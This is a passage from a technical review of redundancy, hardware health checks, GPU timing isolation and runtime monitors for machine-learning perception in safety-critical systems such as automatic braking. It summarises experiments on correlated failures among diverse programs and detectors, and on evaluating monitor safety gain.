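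Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, replied that designers need not leave the differences to chance. They can force diversity by prescribing different methods for different versions. If versions built with method A fail on input x with probability θ_A(x), and those built with method B with probability θ_B(x), then

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

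The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, zero if their difficulties are unrelated, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. For example, if one channel failed only at night and the other only by day, they would never fail together. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the argument to hardware that operates in varying environments, so it also covers sensors.

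This is a good reason to pair a camera with a lidar, which emits its own light and so does not depend on daylight. The benefit is not guaranteed, because designers rarely know θ_A and θ_B. For two-out-of-three systems, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods, except under conditions that nobody can check in practice.

### Experiments with separately written programs

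For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random cases and compared 241 output values per case with those of a trusted reference program.

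Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if programs with their failure rates had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults were subtle. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so a common teacher did not explain them.

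Knight and Leveson concluded that such a system may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that the method is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reached a similar view in their review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*. They found clear evidence that diverse versions improve somewhat on a single version, but no agreement on how much.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. In a million random cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently.

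Programs written in different languages often failed on exactly the same cases. This happened in 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs that Ron and colleagues could compare, which were those where both programs failed at least once. The most common fault was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too big when the points form an obtuse triangle.

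Ron and colleagues then simulated majority voting for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, which they call the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. However, the share with no failures improved much less, from 56% of single programs (27 of 48) to 68% of groups.

One bad program accounts for most of the difference. It failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and without it the mean for single programs would have been about 173. Voting protects against such an outlier, which is valuable when nobody knows in advance which program is bad, but it did little about the shared fault. The groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, so most of them probably contained at least two programs with the same misunderstanding.

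A broader experiment had similar results. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages. Majority voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. These gains were only 43% and 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the shares fell to 27% and 24%.

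Varying the model helped more than varying the programming language, and varying the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary inputs, which is a problem for a safety system because it needs its backup most in unusual situations. The best pairing of two models reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of the better model alone. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models of the time. The failures of the stronger models they did test overlapped less with those of other models, so combinations of newer models may do better.

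All three experiments tested software versions, not perception models. A contest problem has one exactly correct answer, and the faults came from misread specifications, bad geometry and slow algorithms. A pedestrian detector's failures depend on its training data and what the camera can see. Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to both, since some images are harder than others, but the measured percentages don't carry over to perception models.

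### Coverage and certainty of object detectors

There is less evidence for perception. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports tests of committees of up to five networks on simple image-classification tasks, including some committees trained with a penalty for making the same mistakes. The committees fell far short of the performance predicted for independent channels. In preliminary experiments, the penalty could reduce the average correlation between the networks to zero, but the individual networks then performed worse.

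Nagao and Machida propose two measures that describe a group of detectors before anyone has chosen a voting rule. For each image x, they list all the objects at issue, O(x), which includes the real objects and any false boxes. E_i(x) is the set of mistakes that detector i makes, meaning real objects it missed and false boxes it drew. Then, averaged over all images,

coverage = 1 − (mistakes made by every detector) / (all objects in O)

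certainty = 1 − (mistakes made by at least one detector) / (all objects in O)

If a picture contains a person whom both detectors find, a bicycle that only one finds, and a dog that neither finds, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. Coverage is the best result any voter could achieve, and reaching it would require always picking the correct detector when they disagree. Certainty is the worst possible result, because no voting rule discards an object that all the detectors get right. The true reliability lies between the two.

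They tested these measures in the driving simulator CARLA with 2,000 pictures per camera. For accuracy they used mean average precision (mAP), a standard score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or draws false boxes. They added the detectors one at a time, in the order YOLOv8n, RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD:

| Number of detectors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
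| Coverage | 0.806 | 0.904 | 0.932 | 0.950 | 0.956 |
| Certainty | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.628 |
| mAP, any-one voting | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.588 | 0.563 |
| mAP, majority voting | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.609 | 0.559 |
| mAP, unanimous voting | 0.522 | 0.521 | 0.481 | 0.493 | 0.410 |

Each extra detector increased coverage, the chance that at least one detector was right about an object, but reduced the chance that all of them were right. Most of the gain in coverage came from the second detector, and the fifth added almost nothing.

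Accuracy under majority voting peaked at four detectors, but four may not be the ideal number. The rule keeps an object if at least half the detectors found it, which means one vote out of two, two out of three, two out of four, and three out of five. Accuracy rose whenever the required share fell to one half and dropped whenever that share increased. The fifth detector, SSD, was also the weakest.

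RetinaNet alone scored 0.588. Among the combinations in the table, only the majority vote of four detectors beat it, by 0.021. Nagao and Machida also tested all 35 possible groups of three from seven detectors, and under majority voting every group scored lower than RetinaNet alone. So, as with the language models, a designer should compare the group with its best member rather than an average one.

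Coverage and certainty also show how strongly two detectors depend on each other. For any pair, the two error rates add up to (1 − coverage) + (1 − certainty). The closely related detectors YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n had a coverage of 0.855 and a certainty of 0.768, so their error rates add up to 0.377. If their errors were independent, the share of joint mistakes would be the product of the two error rates, which is at most 0.036 for that sum. The actual share was 0.145, about four times as high. For FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, the share of joint mistakes was 0.071, less than twice the maximum under independence for that pair.

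Nagao and Machida recommend choosing a third detector that has low certainty with both existing ones, because its correct detections then differ from theirs. Adding RT-DETR to FCOS and SSD on this basis gave the highest coverage of any group of three, 0.947, but the group's mAP under majority voting was 0.557, lower than that of FCOS alone. Low certainty can also mean that one detector is poor, so the rule works best among detectors of similar quality.

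Using one detector with five camera views raised coverage to 0.903 but lowered mAP under majority voting from 0.522 to 0.374, and the other two rules also did worse. The camera positions probably caused the drop. The outer cameras sat 60 cm to either side of the central one, and Nagao and Machida judged all the boxes against the central view. If the cameras point in the same direction, a 60 cm offset shifts a person half a metre wide by more than their own width in the image, at any distance. The boxes then no longer overlap, so the voter counts one pedestrian as two. Converting the boxes to positions on the road before voting might avoid this loss.

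The experiment covered one simulated town, so the exact scores may not hold on real roads.

### Do the failure rates of separate sensors multiply?

Mobileye separates the sensors as well as changing the network. One channel uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each builds a complete picture of the surroundings. Many competitors instead start by merging the data from all sensors into one picture. Mobileye claims that the probability of its system missing a critical object is the product of the probabilities that each channel misses it.

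If two channels fail independently, each can be validated separately, which takes far less testing than validating the combined system. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calculates the difference for channels that each have one dangerous sensing failure per 10⁴ hours, which gives the combination one per 10⁸ hours. Showing a rate of one in 10⁴ hours with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, while showing one in 10⁸ takes about 300 million. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* accordingly promises validation with tens of thousands of hours of data instead of hundreds of millions.

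The multiplication treats each hour of driving as one trial. This is conservative in one respect, because two brief failures in the same hour would seldom overlap. It also assumes that either channel alone can make the car brake, as in any-one voting, so the false objects from both channels add up. Its serious weakness is that it assumes the channels fail independently.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes have difficulty separating a stationary object from the background, so both may miss it at the same time. This does not directly refute Mobileye, because radar and lidar belong to the same channel in its design, but it shows that sensors based on different physics can still have difficulty with the same objects. A camera and a lidar on the same car may likewise both fail to detect a child behind a parked van, or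 both lose range in thick fog.

Even a weak correlation between the channels' failures would undo most of the benefit of redundancy. If the camera channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the radar and lidar channel fails in 1% of those hours, the combined rate is 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is a hundred times higher than the 10⁻⁸ expected if the failures were independent. To reach 10⁻⁸, the radar and lidar channel must fail in no more than one in 10,000 of the hours in which the camera channel fails.

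Showing this by ordinary driving would require about 30,000 camera failures with no joint failure. At one camera failure per 10,000 hours, that would take 300 million hours, the amount of driving that the multiplication was supposed to save. The multiplication therefore saves driving only if the developer can support independence in some other way, for example by analysing possible common causes and testing both channels in the conditions that are hardest for each.

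*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) accepts that separate targets for each channel can reduce the testing effort, but requires developers either to verify independence or to include the dependence in their statistics. It compares a binomial model, in which sensor errors are independent, with a beta-binomial model, in which the error probability itself varies, much like θ in Eckhardt and Lee's argument. For two channels with the same failure probability p, the beta-binomial model gives

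P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With p = 10⁻⁴, the second term already equals the first at a correlation of about 0.0001.

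## Checking that the computer is healthy and isolating the model on it

Channels with different models and sensors still fail together if they run on one computer and that computer hangs, overheats or loses power. Engineers guard against this with health checks that don't depend on the computer's task, so the same check works whether the computer detects pedestrians or controls an engine.

### What each check reveals, and how soon

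A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If the program sends one every P milliseconds and the receiver raises an alarm after T milliseconds without one, the receiver detects a crash between T − P and T milliseconds after it happens. With P = 10 and T = 25, the delay is 15 to 25 milliseconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels up to 70 cm. The heartbeat has to come from the loop that does the program's main work, such as object detection, because a separate part of the program would keep sending it after that loop hangs.

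A watchdog timer is a hardware counter that restarts the computer, or cuts off its output, unless the program resets the count in time. It detects failures about as fast as a heartbeat signal, and it still works when the whole computer has hung. A program stuck in a short loop might keep resetting the timer, so some watchdogs also treat a reset that comes too early as a fault. An automated design tool in *Less Manual Work for Safety Engineers* (2020) recommended a watchdog, along with a safety monitor and triplicated hardware, for an adaptive cruise control that could fail by giving wrong output or none.

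A processor can also keep running but calculate wrongly. To detect this, a question-and-answer watchdog, usually a separate chip, sends the processor a number and checks that the right answer comes back within a set time. Designers can make the answer depend on markers that the program collects at each step, so a skipped step also produces a wrong answer. If the chip sends a question every 10 milliseconds and tolerates two wrong answers in a row, it reacts within about 30 milliseconds of the fault. But it detects only faults that affect the test calculation. The main processor normally does that calculation, so the watchdog misses defects in the graphics processor beside it.

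Deadline checks time each result and detect a late one as soon as the deadline passes. Sequence checks use a counter in each message to detect lost, repeated or swapped messages when the next one arrives.

Memory tests can take much longer to find a fault. An error-correcting code reveals a flipped bit when the processor next reads it, but a self-test that runs only at start-up won't find a defect that develops afterwards until the next start, perhaps hours later. A program can also compute a checksum over the network's weights in the background and compare it with the original value. Scanning 25 million 32-bit weights (100 megabytes) at 10 megabytes per second takes 10 seconds, during which the detector may process 300 images with a corrupted weight.

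Sensor self-tests that run continuously find broken wires and short circuits within milliseconds, but purely electrical tests would miss a dirty camera lens. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's account of a car-industry safety concept, recommends pairs of sensors with separate power supplies and different response curves. For example, if one pedal sensor always gives twice the voltage of the other, a short circuit between them is detectable because it makes the voltages equal.

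Voltage monitors can react within microseconds, often before a sagging supply causes wrong calculations. Temperature changes over seconds or minutes, so a temperature check can give a warning before anything fails. In an example from *EGAS Architecture Concept*, a power converter reduces its output and requests more cooling at one temperature, and shuts down at a higher one.

### The three levels of E-Gas

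Audi, BMW, Porsche, Volkswagen and Daimler combined many of these checks in E-Gas, a monitoring concept for engines with an electronic accelerator pedal (*E-gas Monitoring Concept*, 2019). An error in the computer of such an engine could make the car accelerate by itself.

Level 1 performs the function itself, such as turning the pedal position into engine torque, and checks its own sensors and actuators. Level 2 monitors the function by reading Level 1's inputs and outputs, and intervenes if, for example, the engine delivers more torque than the pedal position permits. Level 3 monitors the computer, using memory and processor tests and a question-and-answer watchdog on a separate chip that can shut off the output independently of the main processor. Texas Instruments, which makes microcontrollers for such systems, suggests running Levels 1 and 2 on two processing units of the same microcontroller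 and adding an external device for Level 3.

A broken shut-off path could go unnoticed until an emergency, so E-Gas requires testing it in every driving cycle. E-Gas also grades the reactions to a fault, with stopping the engine as the last resort. The system first records an "assumed defect" and treats it as confirmed only after it has lasted for a set time or number of events.

This arrangement is a single channel with diagnostics. *EGAS Architecture Concept* considers it suitable up to ASIL B and prefers two channels with diagnostics for ASIL C and D. It also notes that automated driving increasingly needs systems that keep working after a fault, which a single channel cannot do once its computer fails.

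### A late inference and a frozen output

A designer could apply E-Gas to automatic braking as follows. Level 1 consists of the camera, a pedestrian detector on a graphics processor, and the program that decides when to brake. Level 2 is a small program on another processor core that checks this decision and the age of the data it was based on. Level 3 is a watchdog chip that can disconnect the braking request. A new image arrives every 33 milliseconds, and the detector normally takes 20 milliseconds to process it.

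Processing one image now takes 70 milliseconds because another program is using the graphics processor. The Level 1 deadline passes after 33 milliseconds, so the braking program records an assumed defect and keeps using the previous list of boxes. When the late list arrives, the previous one describes a street scene 103 milliseconds old. If Level 2 accepts data up to 150 milliseconds old, it does not intervene for this single delay. If no list arrived, Level 2 would intervene 117 milliseconds after the camera took the first unprocessed image. The Level 3 chip raises no alarm because the main processor still answers its questions correctly. It would raise one only if the overload also stopped the Level 2 program and the answers depended on that program's markers.

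In the second case, a software fault makes the detector read the same stored image repeatedly, so it sends identical boxes every 33 milliseconds. It still sends its heartbeats and meets its deadlines. If the camera numbers each image and the detector sends that number with the boxes, the sequence check at Level 1 detects the repetition at the next message. But if the detector numbers the messages itself, the count keeps rising and the check passes. Level 2 may still detect that the boxes around parked cars are not growing as the car approaches them, but not if the repeated list of boxes is empty. Level 3 again raises no alarm.

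The main limit of all these methods is that a healthy computer can deliver a wrong inference on time. If a detector processes a new image in 20 milliseconds but misses a road worker in reflective strips, the checks find no fault, because the processor is calculating correctly, the memory is intact and the message has the right number. In an engine, Level 2 can catch wrong results because a simple formula gives the permitted torque for each pedal position. No such formula exists for pedestrians in an image, so Level 2 would need a monitor of the model's behaviour or an independent way of perceiving the street.

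### Isolation in memory and time

Levels 1 and 2 often share a chip, so a fault in the large Level 1 program must not disable the small program that monitors it. Memory isolation prevents one program from changing another's data. A circuit called a memory management unit checks every memory access and blocks any outside the regions assigned to the running program. Graphics processors can read and write memory without going through the main processor's unit, so they need a similar circuit of their own.

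*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says that software for running neural networks usually needs a large operating system with less predictable timing and more openings for attackers. Its design therefore keeps the networks and the safety-critical functions in two isolated domains on one computer. A hypervisor, which divides a computer into several virtual ones, can create such domains. For its IGX Thor computer, NVIDIA offers a hypervisor that runs Linux alongside QNX, an operating system for time-critical work. Thor also has an on-chip safety section with its own clocks and power line. A separate microcontroller monitors faults and triggers a safe response, much like Level 3 of E-Gas.

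Isolation in time means that one program cannot delay another. Giving each program its own processor core achieves only part of this, because the cores share caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data. When one program fills a shared cache, it displaces another program's data, which must then be fetched from the much slower main memory. Some chips let designers reserve part of the cache for each program. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) found this less effective on NVIDIA's Orin computer than on two other chips, and attributed the difference to an additional Orin cache that the method does not divide. Moving the interfering program to another group of cores with its own cache worked better, leaving little or no slowdown in an image-processing test.

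Access to main memory is another bottleneck. On the smaller Orin Nano, the main processor and the graphics processor compete for the same memory bus, according to *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026). A program that only copies large files can therefore slow down the pedestrian detector without using the graphics processor.

### Why inference takes a variable time on graphics processors

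*Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) measured how much such interference matters. It ran one network repeatedly on the same input with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained networks on graphics processors. The times are in milliseconds:

| Condition | Inferences | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
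| Undisturbed | 500 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 3.92 |
| Light load on memory | 2,000 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 6.79 |
| Load on storage | 300 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.88 |

Memory load and storage load each raised the mean inference time by about 20%, but the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of inferences finish, rose by 26% under memory load and 82% under storage load. Even without load, the slowest inference took more than three times the mean. The maxima are not directly comparable, because a longer series of inferences has more chances to include an extreme delay.

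The 99th percentile of latency is a weak criterion for a safety deadline. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* proposes two acceptance conditions, one of which is that the 99th percentile must not exceed 100 milliseconds in a device that runs ten inferences a second. Such a device runs 36,000 inferences an hour, so 360 of them could be late without violating this condition.

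Part of the delay arises because the main processor normally has to start the work on the graphics processor. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) compared this with a method that keeps control on the graphics processor. Without interference, the slowest inferences took about as long with either method. Under interference, the conventional method had occasional long delays, while the new method's times varied by only 9 to 86 microseconds, depending on the network.

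Giving the program a higher priority does not necessarily help. *FALCON* (2026), which tested a different type of accelerator, measured on the main processor the time from submitting a job to its completion, which is the delay that a deadline check would measure. Real-time priority made the longest delays worse, but reserving whole processor cores for the program greatly reduced them. A likely reason is that the program kept checking whether the accelerator had finished, and at high priority this may have prevented system tasks that the result depended on from running.

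The input can also affect processing time. Some perception systems save time by processing only the interesting part of each image. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) found that this makes processing time vary more, because the size of the selected part changes. In its test of three networks on three graphics cards, the delay in merging their results was much larger than the variation of the individual networks would suggest. But in a network that *FALCON* examined, the number of objects in the scene had practically no correlation with the delay (0.01), so a busy street would not be a useful warning of a late result.

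When several programs share a graphics processor, a designer can restrict access to one program at a time. *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU* (2024) tried several ways of enforcing this on an older NVIDIA computer, and two of them isolated the programs' work on the graphics processor. This reduced the performance of programs that alternate between the main processor and the graphics processor. The method also did not address interference between the two processors.

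Power limits can also cause delays. According to *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026), the power limit on the Orin Nano kept the GPU's clock speed low. On the Orin AGX, which can draw twice as much power, one of two inference programs was almost perfectly isolated from the other, although the background program missed some of its deadlines. A designer would have to make sure that the safety-critical model does not run in the background.

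### The SAFEXPLAIN safety patterns

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that ran from 2022 to 2025 under the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, tried to combine these methods on an NVIDIA Orin. Agirre, Yarza and Abella describe its reference architecture, which is modeled on E-Gas. They applied it in three safety patterns, each meeting more safety requirements than the last.

The project's interim report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, distinguishes three roles for a learned component: adding safety-related information, intervening in the management of safety, and performing the safety function itself. In a car, the network might highlight pedestrians on a display, request braking from a conventional controller that can refuse, or decide alone when to brake. The three patterns probably correspond to these roles. The project's space demonstration used Safety Pattern 2, and insideHPC's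 *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) says the network in that demonstration influences decisions without making them alone.

The software consists of replaceable blocks. An inference block runs the model, and diagnostic blocks look for faults such as a failing sensor. Supervision blocks estimate whether a prediction can be trusted, for instance by checking whether the input resembles the training data.

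To protect against hardware faults, the project runs the model two or three times. Runs that share one graphics processor have to differ, because otherwise a broken circuit may corrupt them all in the same way. *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs* notes that powerful graphics processors have no built-in way to make the runs differ. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (Caro, Brando and Abella, 2024) therefore changes the input slightly, for example by adding a little random noise to the image. The numbers inside the network then differ between runs, so a defective multiplier will probably corrupt them differently. Since healthy runs no longer match bit for bit, the system compares what their outputs mean, such as whether both found a pedestrian in roughly the same place.

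Caro and colleagues also intend the repeated runs to catch some of the model's own mistakes. This could work in borderline cases, where a little added noise pushes the confidence score across the detection threshold. But a detector that reliably overlooks reflective strips will probably overlook them with added noise too. Repeated runs also can't keep the system working if the graphics processor they share hangs. And two 20-millisecond runs, one after the other, take longer than the 33 milliseconds between images.

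The space demonstration ran on an Orin AGX and simulated a spacecraft approaching a satellite. A network estimated the satellite's position and orientation from camera images. The developers added sensor noise, delayed some images and disturbed the model. AIKO, the company that led the space case study, reports in *SAFEXPLAIN* that the diagnostics detected every injected anomaly while another part of the system kept assessing whether docking was feasible.

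This shows that the blocks can run together on one computer and respond to these disturbances. It is weak evidence of how reliably they do so, because AIKO reports neither the number of trials nor the detection delays. Even if the system had detected the anomaly in all of 20 independent trials, it could still, at 95% confidence, miss up to 14% of such anomalies. AIKO also does not report how often the diagnostics raised false alarms, and frequent false alarms could prevent a spacecraft from docking by making it break off healthy approaches.

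## Monitors that judge whether the model can be trusted on an input

Health checks on the computer cannot reveal that a detector has missed a road worker. To catch that error, a monitor has to examine the image, or the network's response to it, and judge whether the output can be trusted. If the monitor rejects the output, the system stops or switches to a simpler fallback. The monitor has no correct answer to compare the output with, so it relies on indirect signs that the output may be wrong.

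### Three questions with different answers

A monitor can check whether the system is inside its operating conditions, whether the input resembles the training data, or whether the model is likely to be wrong on that input. Engineers call the specified operating conditions the operational design domain (ODD). For automatic braking, the ODD might be paved roads in dry weather at up to 130 km/h. An input unlike the training data is out of distribution (OOD). *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls an input out of model scope if the model gets it wrong. A model's scope is therefore the set of inputs it gets right, and retraining can change that set. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term differently, counting an input as out of scope if the network's internal values lack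 the features that its predictions rely on.

An input can resemble the training data and still violate the operating conditions. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in the public training set lay within the approach path they had specified. If a network were trained on the whole set, views like those in the other 36% would resemble its training data, although the landing system should never have to use them.

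Models often handle unfamiliar inputs correctly. Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs and gave them to an image classifier that had labelled 93.7% of the originals correctly. It labelled 80.4% correctly at twice the brightness and 37.9% at four times. A monitor that rejected every image at twice the brightness as unfamiliar would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. The classifier also made errors on the most familiar inputs, mislabelling 127 of its 50,000 training images.

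Guérin and colleagues therefore regard unfamiliarity as only a proxy for error, and they tested how good a proxy it is. They mixed ordinary test images with foreign ones and used their knowledge of each image's source to simulate a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. In one group of tests, the foreign images showed objects for which the network had no label, so every answer to them was wrong. Even there, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most tests, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. With altered images and adversarial attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. Since the simulated detector already identified every foreign image, better OOD detection cannot prevent these missed errors and mistaken rejections.

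### Rules on position and attitude

An ODD monitor compares sensor readings with fixed limits, which can be much tighter for the network than for the vehicle. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, flew a drone that used a network to detect people on a landing site. The operation allowed altitudes up to 100 metres, speeds up to 15 metres per second and camera angles up to 45°, but the network's limits were 20 to 50 metres, 10 metres per second and 10°. At higher altitudes a person fills too few pixels, and fast flight can blur the image.

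The runway monitor of Dario and colleagues works in three steps:

1. It reads the aircraft's position and attitude, meaning how the aircraft is tilted and turned, for the moment when the camera took the picture.
2. It checks six values. The aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2° to 3.8°, and at most 4° to either side. Roll and yaw must lie within 10° of zero, and pitch between −8° and 0°.
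3. If any value is out of range, it rejects the image before the network processes it.

Engineers can verify such a rule completely, but it covers only what the sensors measure. The runway detector's specification also required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the monitor could not check this because the test images had no weather data.

### Limits learned from the training images

An OOD monitor must measure how unusual an image is. For this, Dario and colleagues adapted a simple method from Torens and colleagues that reduces each image to four numbers: brightness, saturation, amount of edges, and entropy, which is high when pixel values vary a lot.

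1. The developers compute the four numbers for every training image.
2. For each property, they fit a smooth curve, a beta distribution, to the values.
3. They choose a small share, for example 1%, and set limits that cut off the most extreme values.
4. In operation, the monitor computes the same four numbers and rejects the image if any of them is outside its limits.

False alarms from the four checks add up. If the developers set each property's limits to exclude 1% of images at each end, up to 8% of ordinary images could fall outside at least one limit.

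Torens and colleagues combine these learned limits, which reject images of a kind that was rare in the network's training data, with fixed limits, which reject images too dark or blurred for any network. Neither kind of limit tests the content of the image. A pedestrian in reflective strips hardly changes the average brightness of a street scene, so the monitor would accept the image.

### Boxes around the network's internal values

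Box abstraction checks whether the network processes an input in the usual way. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) introduced it for image classifiers in *Outside the Box*. The method monitors a layer close to the output, where images of the same class should produce similar values.

1. The developers run the training images through the network and record the values in the watched layer for each image that the network classifies correctly.
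2. They sort the records by class and split each class into clusters of similar records.
3. For each cluster, they store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. Geometrically, these limits form a box.
4. In operation, the monitor records the values for a new image and accepts the network's answer only if they lie inside one of the boxes for the predicted class.

In a small example by Henzinger and colleagues, the monitor watches a layer with two neurons. Five training images of one class give the first neuron values between 0 and 0.04 and the second neuron values between 0.27 and 0.39. If a new image gives 0.20 and 0.35 and the network assigns it to that class, the monitor rejects the answer because 0.20 is above the first neuron's range.

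The check is fast because it needs only two comparisons per neuron for each box. But an answer can still be wrong when the values fall inside a box, because a box also contains combinations that never occurred in training. Smaller clusters leave less empty space in the boxes but cause more false alarms. Developers can enlarge the boxes slightly to accept images whose values fall just outside.

The first step matters because a misclassified training image often lies far from the rest of its class and would stretch the box. In tests by Guérin and colleagues, leaving such images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. In both cases, about 68% of rejections involved real errors.

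The method also assumes that the watched layer distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar objects, which training may not require. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The internal values for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because training had never required the network to separate the two. A related monitor, which measures distance from the usual values, ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

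### Confidence, disagreement and consistency

The easiest warning sign to obtain is a low confidence score from the network itself. Li and colleagues tested such scores on 14 image classifiers. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the classifiers also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. Familiar photographs that showed several objects also often received low confidence. This is a defect in a monitor meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but it may be an advantage in one meant to predict errors, because a classifier is more likely to mislabel an ambiguous picture.

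An ensemble runs several separately trained models and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. Like voting, it cannot detect mistakes that the models share. Li and colleagues add that more training data makes the models agree more, even on inputs unlike any in that data. Disagreement can therefore become a less reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar as the models improve.

Consistency checks look for implausible outputs, such as a bounding box of impossible size or a pedestrian who vanishes from one image to the next. They can also compare the boxes with distances measured by another sensor. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that requires a majority of independent perception models to confirm each object in a safety zone around the car. It raises a flag if their outputs differ by more than the tolerances from the hazard analysis. This check misses a person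 whom all the models overlook, because there is no object to confirm.

Developers can also train a monitor on examples of the failure they want to catch. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains one to recognize when an object detector has missed a person. The monitor uses both signals from inside the detector and a foundation model, which is a large network trained on broad data. This addresses cases where the detector returns no boxes more directly than an OOD score does, but the monitor is also a learned component with gaps in its training.

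### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Three numbers describe how well a monitor works on a test set of n inputs:

safety gain SG = (wrong outputs rejected) / n

residual hazard RH = (wrong outputs accepted) / n

availability cost AC = (correct outputs rejected) / n

SG and RH add up to the model's error rate without a monitor. The share of errors caught is SG / (SG + RH), and the share of correct outputs rejected is AC / (1 − SG − RH). The hypothetical monitor from earlier, which caught 9 of the 10 errors in 1,000 images but rejected 50 correct outputs, has a safety gain of 0.009, a residual hazard of 0.001 and an availability cost of 0.05.

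Counting outputs in this way treats all errors as equally dangerous. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), who introduced the three measures in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define them more generally. They give what happens after each output a safety score S and a mission score M, which measures progress with the task. With E for the average over all inputs,

SG = E[S with the monitor − S without it]

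RH = E[S with a perfect model − S with the monitor]

AC = E[M without the monitor − M with it]

In this form, the safety gain can be negative for some inputs. One of their examples is a drone that must land in an emergency. If the monitor wrongly rejects a good landing zone and no other is available, the drone stops its motors and drops by parachute wherever it is, so the false alarm reduces safety as well as availability.

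### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested the three methods described above, separately and in series. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a false box. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true one was at least 0.7, which is stricter than the usual 0.5. The first three result columns are percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from them, gives the error rate among the outputs that the monitors let through.

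| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Position and attitude (ODD) | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image properties (OOD) | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Boxes (model scope) | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

The network alone was wrong on 20.2% of the images. Together, the monitors caught about half of these errors (9.7% of all images), but they also rejected 39% of the network's correct outputs (31.1% of all images).

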